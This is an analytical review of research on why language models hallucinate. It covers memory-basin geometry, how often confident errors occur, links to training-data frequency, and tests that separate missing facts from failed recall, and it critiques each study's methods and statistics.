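Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, argue that each stored fact has a basin and that a model hallucinates when asked for a fact without one. To know exactly which facts a model had stored, they invented 1,600 entities, named E000000 to E001599, and gave each a random five-digit code. They taught the codes to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 36 layers, by training adapters (small sets of added weights) and keeping the original weights fixed.

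They placed the adapters in different components to see what each component contributes. One adapter changed where attention reads, another changed what it copies, a third changed the MLPs, and a fourth changed all of these. When every training question had the same wording, all four adapters learned all the codes but failed completely on reworded questions. When they varied the wording with 53 templates, the two adapters that changed the MLPs recalled every code, compared with 53% for the adapter that changed what attention copies and 12% for the one that changed where it reads. This fits the recall path, in which early MLPs supply most of the information about the subject.

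Without an adapter, the model declined to give codes for entities outside the set, such as E002000, but with any adapter active, it confidently gave a five-digit code. The MLP adapter gave 95991 for both E002003 and E002004. Every example in the single-wording training ended in a code, which made abstention unlikely, as in the experiments of Kang and colleagues. According to one passage of the paper, the varied-wording training included 1,000 refusals for unknown entities, but according to others it included none.

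### The distance to a stored fact

Liang and colleagues represented each stored entity *i* by a centre *m*(*i*), the average of its final-layer hidden states over several wordings of the question. They then measured how far the hidden state *h* of a new query, taken just before the first digit of the answer, lay from the nearest centre:

*δ* = min over *i* of ‖*h* − *m*(*i*)‖

They call this distance the geometric margin. For an adapter trained with varied wording, it averaged 22 for 200 stored entities and 133 for 100 unseen ones, and a threshold on it separated the two groups perfectly. Output entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible digits, had an AUROC of 0.981. But about 13% of the hallucinations had almost no entropy. An entropy threshold that caught every hallucination would also reject 99.5% of the correct answers, while a margin threshold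 would reject none.

The hidden states thus clearly showed that a code was missing, even when the output probabilities did not. But a large distance from stored facts does not prove that the stored facts have basins. The adapters trained with a single wording also recalled all 1,600 codes in that wording, but the margin barely distinguished stored from unseen entities, with an AUROC of 0.43 for the MLP adapter and 0.54 for the one that changed all components. With only 50 entities, the AUROCs were 0.99 and 1.00. A network can therefore recall its facts perfectly without keeping them in regions separate from those of unseen entities.

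The researchers also tested the original model, without an adapter, on 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents. The margin perfectly separated the 149 right answers from the 47 wrong ones, while entropy had an AUROC of 0.622. But they built the centres only from facts the model had answered correctly, so only the correctly answered questions had their own centres nearby. This makes good separation likely whether or not basins exist. When they used centres from questions about capitals to judge answers about languages, the AUROC fell to 0.171, far below chance. A small network trained to predict the margin for capitals reached 0.887 on languages and continents together, so the hidden states contain some more general information about correctness.

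In one test they did disturb the model, adding random noise to the input vectors for 30 stored entities and checking whether the codes survived. When the noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.5% of the input vector's length, the adapter trained with varied wording made no errors and the adapter trained with a single wording made about 4% errors. At 1%, their error rates were about 6% and 91%. Because each vector has 2,048 coordinates, noise at the 1% level is about 45% as long as the vector (0.01 × √2,048), so the varied-wording adapter's recall was quite robust. This is fair evidence that stored codes behave somewhat like attractors, but the researchers did not repeat the test with unseen entities, so we can't tell whether invented codes do too.

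### Whether an unseen entity has no basin

Liang and colleagues' data only partly support their claim that the hidden state for an unseen entity wanders outside all the basins and the model's final layer still turns it into a confident answer. They followed the hidden states for 60 unseen entities while the model generated its codes. Of these, 31 settled in a memorised basin and 29 did not settle. The runs that settled ended with lower entropy than the others, 0.16 compared with 0.44, so the model was more certain when its hidden state had approached another entity's stored code.

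The codes themselves support the same conclusion. A random five-digit number matches a stored code 1.76% of the time, since there were 1,586 different codes and 90,000 possible numbers. Invented codes matched stored ones 17 to 21 times as often, or roughly 30 to 37% of the time. Only about 16% of the matching codes, or about one in twenty of all invented codes, belonged to the stored entity whose hidden state was nearest. If distance did not affect which stored code was chosen, we would expect the nearest entity's code in only about one match in 1,600, so neighbours do have a small effect.

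The remaining matches may occur because the model completes familiar sequences of digits. Of the 1,586 stored codes, about 176 begin with any given digit, about 18 with any given pair and fewer than two with any given three digits. Once the model has written three digits, its training may favour the one or two codes that continue them. This would also explain why, before the first digit, the hidden states of only 9 of 100 unseen entities leaned towards a particular entity. The query for E002050, for example, moved towards E001050, whose name differs by one digit. Even these nine were about 120 from the nearest centre, compared with 134 for the rest and 22 for stored entities.

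An unseen entity therefore has no basin of its own, but its hidden state may still fall inside another one. Liang and colleagues attribute most of the matches to a bias in the model's output towards codes it has learned, which this report calls pattern completion. Their explanation is supported by how the match rate varied with the adapters' placement. With a single wording and the smallest adapters, invented codes matched stored ones 26.5% of the time when training had changed the MLPs, but only 4% when it had changed where attention reads. A larger adapter on all components raised the rate to 80.5%, although its margin did not separate stored from unseen entities.

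### A scaling law for confident errors

Liang and colleagues also propose a law for how often a wrong answer is highly confident:

*C* = exp(−*c*/Δ̄)

*C* is the share of wrong answers that are highly confident, meaning their output entropy is below 0.1, and Δ̄ is the average gap between the two highest logits in wrong answers. Entropy falls below 0.1 when this gap exceeds about 5. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution with mean Δ̄, the share above 5 is exp(−5/Δ̄). The constant that best fits the data is slightly larger, about 5.9. With that constant, about 0.3% of wrong answers are highly confident when the average gap is 1, and about 14% are when it is 3.

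The law accounted for 88% of the variation in tests of 12 models, with 0.36 to 14 billion parameters, on two sets of quiz questions. Larger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors tended to be confident. For Qwen2.5-14B, confident errors made up about 18% of all answers on one set and 7% on the other. Size only partly explained the share of errors that were confident, because on the second set the share was 20.2% for Mistral-7B and 2.5% for a Falcon model of about the same size.

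The law relates two measures of the output probabilities, so it would also hold for a network without basins. The wrong answers also include cases where the model learned the fact poorly or failed to recall it. The law shows that low entropy is poor evidence that a model knows an answer, but it cannot explain why any particular answer is wrong.

### A default basin

Cherukuri and Varshney propose that when a model hallucinates, its hidden state falls into a default basin. They place the basin's centre at the average hidden state for about a thousand uninformative prompts, such as "The" or "Hello". A hidden state that entered the basin would lose the details of the question, and later layers would pull it further towards the centre. The output would then be nearly the same for every question.

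This claim is too strong for a typical invented fact. If a model names a sport for Michael Batkin, it has kept the information that the question is about sport. A default basin could explain the answer only if each relation, such as which sport a person plays, had its own basin. The centre of the sport basin would have to be estimated from questions about many unknown athletes.

The proof that such basins form also largely assumes that the layers are contractive. It bounds the contraction factor by *L*(1 + *A* + *F*), where *A* and *F* limit how strongly attention and the MLP respond to a change in the hidden state, and *L* does the same for the normalisation step. Cherukuri and Varshney assume that *L* is below 1 and conclude that the whole bound can be too. But with *L* = 0.9 and *A* = *F* = 0.2, the bound is 1.26, which allows distances to grow, so the proof needs a further reason for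 the layers to be contractive.

In their experiments, they used the average hidden states of correct and hallucinated answers as centres, so the results do not directly test the default state. How well the two groups separated depended heavily on the questions and the model:

| Model | HaluEval, short answers | TruthfulQA, common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.983 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.727 | 0.607 |
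| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.571 | 0.944 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.704 | 0.939 |

The values are AUROCs. Cherukuri and Varshney expected clear basins for questions with one right answer and overlapping basins for misconceptions. The smaller models fit this pattern, but the larger ones, which they tested on only 1,000 examples per set, show the opposite.

The HaluEval prompts already contained an answer from the data set, which also supplied the labels. The hidden states may therefore reflect how a model reads a false answer, which need not resemble how it invents one. On a third set of questions, right and wrong answers were perfectly separated at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B. The network has done little processing at that point, so the separation may only reflect differences in wording or length.

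The researchers also moved hidden states for correct answers towards the average for hallucinations, and a classifier then rated them as more likely to be hallucinated. This was almost bound to happen, because the classifier had learned to distinguish these two groups. They intervened during generation on only five prompts.

### Stable states between memories

A network can also have attractors that nobody stored. A spurious minimum is a stable state of a memory model that corresponds to no stored pattern. Hoover and colleagues describe an energy function that creates many of them while leaving the stored patterns intact. The energy is low where the following sum over stored patterns *ξ* is high:

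*s*(*x*) = Σ max(0, 1 − (*β*/2)(*x* − *ξ*)²)

Suppose the network stores the numbers −1 and 1, and *β* is 1. The sum then equals 1 at both stored numbers, drops to 0.83 at −0.41 and 0.41, and rises to 1 again at 0. The network therefore has a third stable state at 0, halfway between its two memories, and an input of 0.2 leads there.

The more common energy function uses exponentials, and its gradient involves a softmax like the one that weights tokens in attention. With that function, a minimum at 0 appears only when *β* is 1 or less, where the two original memories have merged into it. Hoover and colleagues prove more generally that this function cannot add new minima while keeping every memory exactly. If no stored pattern is well separated from the others, the network settles near the average of all the patterns, which resembles a default basin.

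These results concern memory models, and transformer layers are not known to minimise any single energy function. But the results suggest a possible origin for answers that belong to no stored entity, which made up about 63 to 70% of the invented codes. A blend of two memories could be as stable as a real one, so an answer's stability would not show that the model had learned it. But a model can also assemble a new code digit by digit without relying on a stable state, and Liang and colleagues did not test which of these happened.

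### Runs that split between right and wrong answers

Sampling offers another way to look for basins, because the same prompt can lead to different answers. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, ran 61 prompts through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 28 layers, and sampled 20 continuations of each. A prompt counted as split if at least two continuations were correct and at least two were hallucinated. This was true of 27 prompts:

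| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Split |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 14 | 12 |
| Invented person, place or theory | 22 | 8 |
| Simple fact | 14 | 4 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2 |
| Common misconception | 3 | 1 |
| Several steps of reasoning | 4 | 0 |

(A summary table in the paper lists 13 split prompts with a false premise, but the full results contain 12.)

Asked for the capital of Myanmar, the model answered Naypyidaw in 3 runs and Yangon, the former capital, in 17. It had stored the right answer but usually gave the more famous city. By contrast, when prompts were about invented subjects, 89% of continuations were hallucinated on average, and half of the prompts never produced a correct one. So when a fact was missing, running the model again often could not have produced a right answer.

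On the split prompts, right and wrong runs nearly always diverged at the first generated token. Akarlar interprets this as the model committing early to one of two basins. But once one run has written "Yangon" and another "Naypyidaw", they are continuing different texts, so their probabilities would differ even without basins.

Patching between runs of the same prompt provides stronger evidence. Akarlar replaced one hidden state in a wrong run with the corresponding state from a correct run, and also did the reverse. Each test had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts. At the most effective layer, a wrong state turned 87.5% of correct runs into hallucinations, while a correct state repaired only 33.3% of wrong runs. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar interprets this difference as a sign that the hallucination basin is easy to enter and hard to leave.

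The asymmetry may have a simpler explanation. When Akarlar sampled these prompts again without any patch, only 10.4% of the answers were correct. If a patch merely disrupts a run and causes the model to generate a new answer, that answer will usually be wrong. Testing this would require disturbing correct runs harmlessly, for example with a patch from another correct run, but the study includes no such control.

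The rates also varied considerably between repetitions. The patch that corrupted 87.5% of runs in one series corrupted only 58 to 67% in others. Repairing four successive steps instead of one raised the success rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. Akarlar sees this as a sign of a deep basin, but another series reached 29.2% by repairing a single step.

Akarlar also measured how well hallucination can be predicted from the prompt, before the model writes anything. A linear probe on the last prompt token predicted each prompt's hallucination rate with a correlation of 0.776. Among prompts about invented subjects alone, the correlation was −0.05, so the probe could not predict which invented names were more likely to mislead the model. It had apparently learned to recognise the kind of prompt, which largely determines how often this model hallucinates.

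### No basin, a default basin or a neighbour's basin

The three readings predict different results for a pair of simple tests on facts that a model has never seen:

| Reading | Another unknown name replaces the first | A small disturbance moves the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| No basin | Hidden states stay apart, though the answers may agree | It does not return |
| Default basin | Hidden states draw together, and the answer stays the same | It returns to the default |
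| Neighbour's basin | The answer follows the most similar stored name | It returns to the neighbour's state |

If there is no basin, the distance from stored facts is a usable sign that the fact is missing. That favours the narrower retrieval-failure account, in which a model errs because it does not act on such a sign. The margin measurements support this account for one kind of adapter, but they do not show whether a model could use the distance to abstain. The distance also cannot explain which code the model invents. Pattern completion explains that better, because the invented codes often match stored ones.

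A default basin would support pattern completion as the explanation, because the subject's name would no longer affect the answer. The unassociated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues describe fit this reading fairly well, since their final hidden states were more alike than those of correct answers. But these states may be similar simply because the names contributed little and the questions had the same form.

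When the hidden state ends up in a neighbour's basin, the model recalls a fact about somebody else. This is pattern completion based on the name, as probably happened with the strangers in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment. It is not strictly a retrieval failure, because the model had no stored fact about the subject. E002050 and the 16% of matches show that this happens, but the other 84% suggest that it accounts for only a small part of the invented codes.

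## Corpus studies: whether wrong answers follow training-data frequency

Liang and colleagues could compare each invented code with the stored ones because they had written the training data themselves. For a model trained on the web, researchers have to search a huge collection of text for both the right and wrong answers and count how often each occurs.

### Searching a training corpus

The simplest measure is how often the words of an answer occur in the training data. A co-occurrence count is more specific, since it is the number of documents that mention both the subject and the answer. But it doesn't reflect what is stated about them. For example, a document containing the sentence "Barack Obama was not born in Kenya" still adds to the count for Obama and Kenya.

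To find exact phrases, researchers search for n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. They sort all positions in the corpus by the text that begins there. This sorted list, called a suffix array, places all occurrences of a phrase next to one another. A program finds each end of that block by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 40 steps for 1.3 trillion tokens. Exact search misses paraphrases, so a fact may be in the corpus even if the phrase is not.

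Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers either study one of the few models with public data, such as OLMo, or search a public collection that probably overlaps with the unpublished data. A fact's absence from that collection is weak evidence that the model never saw it.

### Package names and meetings that never happened

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models and traced some of the false statements to corpora. They call an error type A if the data contained the right fact, type B if it contained the wrong one or a true one that the model took out of context, and type C if it contained none of these. An error can be both A and B. Type A includes facts the model under-learned and facts it stored but did not recall. An error about a missing fact can only be type B or C.

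In one task, models wrote Python programs to solve problems from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The researchers checked each imported package against the official Python index and searched corpora for the names that the index did not list. Some of the results were:

| Model | Corpus searched | Invented names found |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma, its own training data | 28 of 73 (38%) |
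| Llama-2-70B | C4, as a substitute | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4, as a substitute | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4, as a substitute | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText, as a substitute | 13 of 25 (52%) |

The highest figure, 72%, comes from only 29 names and a substitute corpus. The researchers read some of the matching documents and found the names of projects' own modules, outdated packages, and functions that belong to other packages. The models had apparently learned these names and used them in the wrong place. A few names were hardly errors, such as *rest_framework*, which programs do import although the index lists the package as *djangorestframework*. Others, such as "container", would appear in almost any large collection of text. The researchers did not search for comparable names that no model had produced, so the percentages probably overstate how often a model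 repeated a name because it had seen it.

Another task gave nearly the opposite result. The researchers paired famous people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, and asked models to describe their "famous meeting". GPT-4 never described one, while OLMo did in about two thirds of cases. The researchers examined 100 invented meetings from each of three models and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had little or no text about the meetings to copy. The invented accounts fit pattern completion well, but the question supplied the false premise, and the researchers did not check whether details such as the place were typical of real meetings.

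By contrast, when models named the wrong universities for US senators, the correct ones often appeared in C4. Missing data therefore cannot explain these errors, which are classed as type A. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

### Surnames, professions and the Adve case

A wrong answer that no document states can still follow from regularities in the documents. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied spurious correlations, which help to predict an answer without determining it. For example, a surname ending in "kov" makes a Russian birthplace more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The researchers invented 20,000 people and trained small models on half of them. With probability *ρ*, a person's surname determined an attribute such as birthplace. Otherwise, the researchers drew the attribute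 at random.

When *ρ* was high, the models tended to give people absent from the training data the attribute that went with their surname. This comes close to testing whether wrong answers follow training-data frequency, because some answers were more likely than others for an unknown person. Zucchet and colleagues could not test this because the cities in their data were equally common. As *ρ* rose, models trained to abstain did so less often on unknown people and recalled fewer facts about known ones. Models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters all showed this decline.

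However, following the surname gives the right answer for at least 90% of new people drawn by the same rule if *ρ* is 0.9. A theorem in the paper shows why such guesses are hard to detect. In its simplified task, each example is labelled +1 or −1. In some regions of the input space, 99% of examples have the same label, and elsewhere the labels are random. The average label in a region where +1 dominates is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that fits all its training data and also generalises well will give new examples in such a region an output close to 0.98. These examples therefore pass a confidence threshold below that value, as the memorised ones do. Low confidence identifies new examples only where the labels are random.

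In this theory, a confident guess counts as a hallucination even when it is right 99% of the time. The theorem is therefore about distinguishing guesses from memorised facts, not false answers from true ones.

The researchers then tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two open models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They took the most common of ten answers to each question and measured its association with the question in Wikipedia:

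*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

*A* is the set of articles that mention something named in the question, and *B* is the set that mention the answer. This score, the Jaccard similarity, is 0 if no article mentions both and 1 if the two sets are identical. When the score was higher, the ten answers agreed more often and the models reported higher confidence. Methods for detecting hallucinations in the two open models became less accurate as the score rose, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest scores.

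One question was which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" had a score of 0.0785 with the wrong society, about eight times its score of 0.0099 with the right one. Adve's own name also had a higher score with the wrong society, 0.0006 against 0.0002.

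Wang and colleagues think the model had very probably seen the right fact in training. The case therefore looks like knowledge overshadowing and does not show what happens when a fact is missing. They did not report whether another prompt could elicit the right answer, so the fact may have been under-learned, or stored but not recalled.

A low score may reflect an obscure name more than a weak association. If a name appears in only three articles and a society in 5,000, their score cannot exceed 3/5,000, or 0.0006, even if all three articles mention the society. The Adve example also includes only two societies. To show that frequency predicted the answer, one would have to check that no other society had a stronger association with computer scientists.

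### Word sequences that trigger an answer

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* extends the idea of association from names and professions to any sequence of words in a prompt, including words that do not stand next to each other. The association between such a sequence *s* and an answer *o* is

Ψ(*o*, *s*) = log(*P*(*o*|*s*)/*P*(*o*))

where *P*(*o*) is the probability that the model's output contains the answer, averaged over all prompts, and *P*(*o*|*s*) is the same probability for prompts that contain *s*. If the sequences act independently, the log-probability of an answer to a particular prompt is log *P*(*o*) plus the sum of the associations.

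Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Elton John" appears in 0.1% of outputs, in 0.4% when the prompt contains "singer" and in 2% when it contains "Lion King". "Singer" multiplies the probability by 4 and "Lion King" by 20, so a prompt with both gives 8%. In a real example, OLMo-7B was completing a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name began with "El". It wrote "Elton John", who was not born there, although Elvis Crespo would have fitted. Elton John wrote songs for *The Lion King*, and a sentence stating that the singer had never watched the film made his name more likely, even though it denied the connection.

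The independence assumption is strong because "Lion King" also contains "Lion" and "King", so the sum can count the same evidence more than once. The associations also describe the model's outputs, not its training text. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* separately reports that the sequences it traces have matching associations in the training corpus. This supports a link to frequency, but the tracing starts from a known wrong answer, so it does not test whether that answer could have been predicted from the corpus.

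In the framework, a prompt about a rare fact contains no sequence strongly associated with either the right or the wrong answer. The paper attributes the resulting errors to randomness in decoding. But its formula still contains the term log *P*(*o*), which favours answers that are common overall. The paper sets this term equal for the right and wrong answers to simplify the comparison, which removes one of the effects that pattern completion predicts when a fact is missing.

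### Changing how often a fact appears

Counting alone cannot show that frequency causes an answer, so Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed the frequency themselves in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They studied errors that models make despite having the right fact. For example, they told a model that a musician was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars, and asked it to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The model chose Clapton, even though he had been associated with the All-Stars. A strong link between Clapton and the record label could explain this choice.

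In their account, the right association *r* competes with a wrong one *w*, and the odds for question *q* are

*P*(right)/*P*(wrong) ∝ (*π*(*r*)/*π*(*w*)) · (*P*(*q*|*r*)/*P*(*q*|*w*))

where *π* is how common an association is in the training data and *P*(*q*|·) is how strongly the words of the question go with it. If the wrong association is four times as common and the question favours the right one by only two to one, the wrong answer wins by two to one. The formula assumes that the model has picked up these frequencies from its training data.

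To test this, the researchers invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in one. They continued training three models on texts about these people, updating only the last four layers, and varied how unequally one of the shared facts appeared for the two people. A dose of 0 is the balanced condition and 1 the most unequal. The table gives the resulting shift in the model's preference, measured in log-probability per token:

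| Model | Dose 0 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 |

Preference for a person rose with the frequency of the fact in all three models, but by very different amounts. At the highest frequency tested, the relative probability in Llama-3.2 changed by only about 7% per token, which would often leave the answer unchanged. Still, this experiment is better evidence for an effect of frequency than any count in an existing corpus, because the researchers controlled what changed.

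A strong association did not by itself indicate an error. On questions about real scientists, neutralising a keyword changed the model's preference by an average of 0.453 when its answer was wrong and 0.500 when it was right. The researchers also had the model describe each of the two candidates and counted how often it mentioned the keyword. The gap between the candidates was 34 percentage points for wrong answers and 32 for right ones. Two keywords favoured opposite answers somewhat more often when the model was wrong (19.3% of pairs) than when it was right (13.7%).

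Competition between associations also explains only some errors. Tong and colleagues sorted TriviaQA errors using separate tests of the model's knowledge and attributed 11.2% to misleading context. The model seemed to lack the fact in 37.4% of the errors and to have learned something false in 47.6%. Their account applies mainly to the errors from misleading context, since a missing fact cannot compete with other associations.

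### Where counts predict little

If frequency largely determined whether a model hallucinates, counting how often the wording of a question or answer appears in the training data should be a good way to detect hallucinations. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025), using RedPajama-INCITE, a family of models whose training corpus is public. They counted how often n-grams from questions and answers appeared in 1.3 trillion tokens of that corpus. On questions without an accompanying text, counts for the question separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The probability the model assigned to its answer separated them better.

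Answers that were very frequent in the training data were often wrong, as we would expect if the model fell back on common phrases, but below a certain frequency, more frequent answers were more likely to be right. Using counts alongside the model's probabilities helped most on NQ-Open, a set of search-engine questions, where it raised one classifier's accuracy from 59% to 73%. Some of this gain came from detecting faulty outputs, such as a bare "Q:" in place of an answer, rather than invented facts.

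Failing to find a sentence in the same corpus is weak evidence that the fact it states is missing, because the fact may appear in other words. About 21% of the four-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions, and 44% of the five-token ones, did not occur in the corpus. Many were ordinary phrases such as "asked king to send him", and a model has to handle new wording all the time.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) found an even weaker relationship in newer models. The researchers gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 phrases from hospital discharge summaries and asked for their codes in SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical concepts. Between 14% and 19% of the codes were hallucinated, meaning that they did not exist in the current US release. The correlation between a concept's frequency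 and its rate of hallucinated codes was −0.0386, which accounts for about 0.15% of the variation. The frequency of the phrase had no significant effect. More specific concepts had slightly more hallucinations, with a correlation of 0.09.

This is weaker evidence against a frequency effect than it seems. The researchers counted concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries, which are not the models' training data. Doctors also write "MCV" for a blood measurement rather than its SNOMED code, so a concept can be common in hospitals while its code is rare in text. Abbreviations for routine blood tests were among the phrases with the most hallucinations. The correlation also leaves out errors where a model gave a real code for the wrong concept. By the study's scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code for 45% of phrases, a non-existent code for 14% and a real but wrong code for 41%. About three quarters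 of its errors therefore did not affect the result.

The last digit of a SNOMED code is a check digit, which a formula determines from the other digits. Nearly all the malformed codes that the models invented had the wrong check digit. The models had learned what a code looks like, but they did not do the calculation. These whole codes could never have been valid and are unlikely to appear in any training document, although their opening digits may appear there often.

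### What frequency can explain

Frequency in the training data helps to explain both whether a model errs and which wrong answer it gives, but the two depend on different frequencies. Whether it errs depends partly on how often the training data state the fact in question. The deletion experiment in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* is good evidence for this, because removing the relevant documents lowered accuracy. The frequency of the question's words is a poor substitute, since a question about a missing fact can consist entirely of common words.

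Which wrong answer a model gives depends more on how often that answer follows particular cues in the training data, such as a surname or a profession, than on how common it is overall. Wang and colleagues' work with invented people and Tong and colleagues' training experiment support this directly. The evidence for deployed models is much thinner, mostly single cases and broad correlations. An answer's overall frequency predicts little, and for a long string such as a medical code, only the frequency of its parts could matter.

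Even a strong correlation with counts could result from either retrieval failure or pattern completion. One model might have stored Adve's election, failed to recall it and fallen back on the society most associated with computer scientists. Another might never have learned the fact and continued from the words "computer scientist". Both would give the same answer, with identical co-occurrence scores. Counts also vary with other things, such as a subject's fame, which affects how many facts a model has learned about the subject and in how many wordings.

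Controlled changes in frequency remove that last problem, but they don't show how the model produces its answer either. More training examples could strengthen a stored fact that the model retrieves or a general pattern that it continues. To tell these apart in the Adve case, a researcher could block attention to her name. If the answer stayed the same, it would have come from her profession and the wording of the question. The network might still encode the right society without using it.

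## Behavioural tests of deployed models: missing facts or failed recall

Blocking attention to Sarita Adve's name requires access to a model's weights, which the developers of most commercial models keep private. Outsiders can still ask such a model for the same fact in several ways and check whether it ever answers correctly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion in Israel did this for 2,150 facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). In the title, an empty shelf is a fact that the model never stored, and a lost key is a fact that it stored but cannot recall.

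### Ten questions about one fact

The researchers' benchmark, WikiProfile, takes its facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band founded by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model has stored this fact, the researchers give it the page up to the word "bassist" and let it continue. In a second version, the passage ends with a question about the bassist's name. Neither version mentions Paterson.

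The remaining questions come without the passage. Two ask for the bassist in different words, and two reverse the question, giving Paterson's name and asking for the band. Each of the four also has a multiple-choice version.

Every model answers each question eight times, with sampling. If *c* answers are correct and *i* are wrong, the grade for the question is

*g* = *c*/(*c* + *i*)

The grade ignores abstentions and partly correct answers, which are rare. A fact counts as encoded if at least one of the two passage questions has a grade above 0.5, and as known if all four open questions without the passage have grades above 0.5. Suppose a model names Paterson in six of eight continuations, a grade of 0.75, and always answers the direct questions correctly, but gets one reverse question right only four times out of eight. The fact counts as encoded but not as known, because the grade on that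 reverse question is only 0.5.

The researchers tested 13 models with and without thinking, meaning any reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. They measured encoding only without thinking, so that a model could not deduce the missing words. Another language model graded the roughly 4.5 million answers.

### Five profiles

A model that completes the passage about Love and Money correctly can have one of three profiles. It may answer all four questions without thinking (direct recall), answer them only after thinking (recall with thinking), or fail even after thinking (recall failure). A model that cannot complete the passage will usually fail the questions too, which is an encoding failure. Occasionally, it still reaches the right answers by thinking, perhaps because it can infer who played bass in Glasgow bands of the time. Calderon and colleagues call this inference without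 encoding.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0% | 19.0% | 20.3% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | about 4% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 1% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |

Inference without encoding accounts for most of the small remainder. The strongest models had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26 to 34%. For GPT-5, this failure rate was 33.7%, made up of facts it recalled only with thinking (21.5%) and facts it failed to recall even then (12.2%). Thinking therefore recovered about 64% of the facts it had failed to recall. Among all models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but only about 5 to 15% of the facts they had not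 encoded.

The researchers conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall what it has stored. They concede that deduction would produce a similar difference, since a model that lacks one fact often lacks the related facts needed to deduce it. But each question asks for a single stated fact, so a model that has stored the answer doesn't need to deduce it.

In the Gemma 3 family, increasing the size from 1 to 27 billion parameters reduced encoding failures from 85% to 23%, while recall failures grew to about a third of all facts. Since all these facts appear on Wikipedia, most of the small model's encoding failures probably involve facts it didn't learn well enough rather than facts missing from its training data.

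### Reverse questions and little-read pages

GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 83.0% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74.0%. Researchers call this difficulty with reverse questions the reversal curse. For example, the Wikipedia page names the band first, so it trains a model to predict "Bobby Paterson" from "Love and Money" but provides little training in the opposite direction. To recall the band from Paterson's name, the model's early MLPs would have to add the band to the name's hidden state.

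With multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 instead did better on reverse questions (90.7%) than on direct ones (86.0%). Calderon and colleagues infer that the model has stored the link in both directions and only fails to recall it in one. Their own example is a reason for some caution, because a model can answer it without knowing who played bass. The options for the band are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question mentions that former members of Friends Again formed the band, which rules out Friends Again, and a model that links Love and Money with Friends Again can then choose correctly.

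Recall was also worse for facts from little-read pages. GPT-5 had encoded 98.4% of facts from the most-read fifth of pages and 90.7% from the least-read fifth. It directly recalled 77.8% of the encoded facts from the most-read fifth and 52.9% of those from the least-read fifth. Facts from little-read pages probably appear in few training documents, and so in few contexts. A short question contains little of the text that surrounded such a fact in training.

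Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It added 26.4 percentage points for the least-read pages and 16.0 for the most-read ones, and it reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. A model that first writes down what it knows about Love and Money may be supplying the missing context itself. Changing only the wording of a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, so wording does not explain the failures.

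### What the passage test measures

Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for Google Research, conclude that factual errors in the strongest models increasingly come from knowledge that is stored but hard to reach. The evidence supports this well for facts like those in WikiProfile. But the researchers chose facts because models were likely to have encoded them, and developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training data. The 95 to 98% figure therefore does not measure how often models have stored facts about private individuals or obscure companies.

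The two criteria also make a gap between encoding and knowledge likely. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four others. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the rest. It would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and know 66% (0.9⁴), close to the results for the strongest models, even though all the tests were equally hard. In reality, a model that passes one test about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the criteria cannot explain the whole gap. They also cannot explain why models do worse on little-read pages.

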